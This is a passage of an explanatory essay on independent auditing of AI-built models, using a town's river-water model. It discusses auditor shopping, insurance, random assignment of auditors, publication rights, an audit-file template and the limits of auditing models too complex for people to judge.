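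The credit-rating agencies before 2008 show what can happen when companies choose their own auditors. Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an employee doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a faulty river model. A developer that hired one at random would get approval 20% of the time. One that could try each in turn until somebody approved would have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of approval, and the town would see only the favourable report.

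LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers stand to lose their own money if they misjudge the risk. An insurer that had to pay for a town's contaminated water would have a reason to look for hazards missing from the model. It might still lack the knowledge of chemistry to find them, and if 100 towns shared a faulty model, the losses could exceed what the insurer could pay.

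A simpler arrangement for the plant would be to have the water regulator choose the auditor at random from a list of qualified auditors and pay it from a fee on every certificate. A fixed term of several years would stop anyone from dropping the auditor after a bad result. The regulator could face political pressure, as CAISI's case suggests, so the auditor's contract should guarantee the right to publish.

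Auditors' right to decide what they publish is already in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

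In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choices but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo Research, one of the four, published terms that let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. The auditor of the river model could ask for the same terms.

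### The audit file

A report that concludes "the model is adequate" would be of little use to the next auditor, or to another town that wanted to use the model. The auditor should keep a file that lets other people repeat her reasoning, with at least these parts:

| Part | What it records | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Where each record came from, who labelled it, and what anyone removed or filled in | The outlet sensor failed on three days in July, and software filled the gap with forecasts |
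| Assumptions | Premises that nobody has tested, and who accepted them | The factory will not change its process this year |
| Known gaps | Conditions with few or no records | No water above 22 °C and no ammonia sensor |
| Test results | Every test, including the failures, and the pass mark fixed beforehand | Three of 20 peak readings fell outside the forecast ranges, and six would have meant rejection |
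| Conditions for withdrawal | Events that end the certificate, and who has the power to act on them | If the water reaches 22 °C or the supplier revises the model, the duty engineer switches to the backup rule |

The file should also contain a digital fingerprint of the exact model the auditor examined, so that anyone can confirm the verifier used the same one. It should name whoever paid for the audit and every AI the auditor used, along with each AI's base model if the vendor will disclose it.

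The known gaps are the most useful part of the file for both honest readers and attackers. An attacker who learned that the plant had no ammonia sensor would know to put ammonia in the river. The town could publish a redacted version of the file, as Illinois requires for its audits, and give the full version to the regulator and the other towns that use the model.

### Models that exceed human understanding

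An AI may eventually build a model too complicated for any auditor to judge. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus lists, among the possible risks of advanced AI, that models could advance beyond people's ability to evaluate them. Auditors already struggle with current systems. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

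People can compare a model's forecasts with water samples without understanding the model, but only for events they can observe or reproduce in a jar. For other events, the auditor can concentrate on the parts of the model that the certificate uses. If a later river model had a million entries, reading them all at ten minutes each would take her more than 80 working years. But software can list the premises a formal proof uses, so if the proof used only 300 entries, she could read those in 50 hours. The managers could also ask the verifier to search for a proof that used fewer. A proof about every possible state of the river may need most of the entries, though, and she can't tell from the list what the model leaves out.

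The auditor could also insist on a simpler model for the certificate. The supplier's model, with its million entries, might predict tomorrow's chlorine demand to two decimal places, while the certificate relied only on a wide range that chemists could defend from their own measurements. The guarantee would be weaker, but it would no longer depend on the complicated model being correct.

If none of this works, the auditor has to be free to report that she can't judge the model. Apollo's published terms include reporting the questions it could not assess. At the plant, the certificate would exclude any condition that depended on a part of the model the auditor could neither test nor read, and an operator would take over when that condition arose. The town could accept that for a few hot days a year. An auditor who applied the same rule to a model of a national economy might have to exclude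 most of what made the model worth building. The developer would then probably suggest that a more capable AI do the audit, and the auditor would have to ask where that AI came from.
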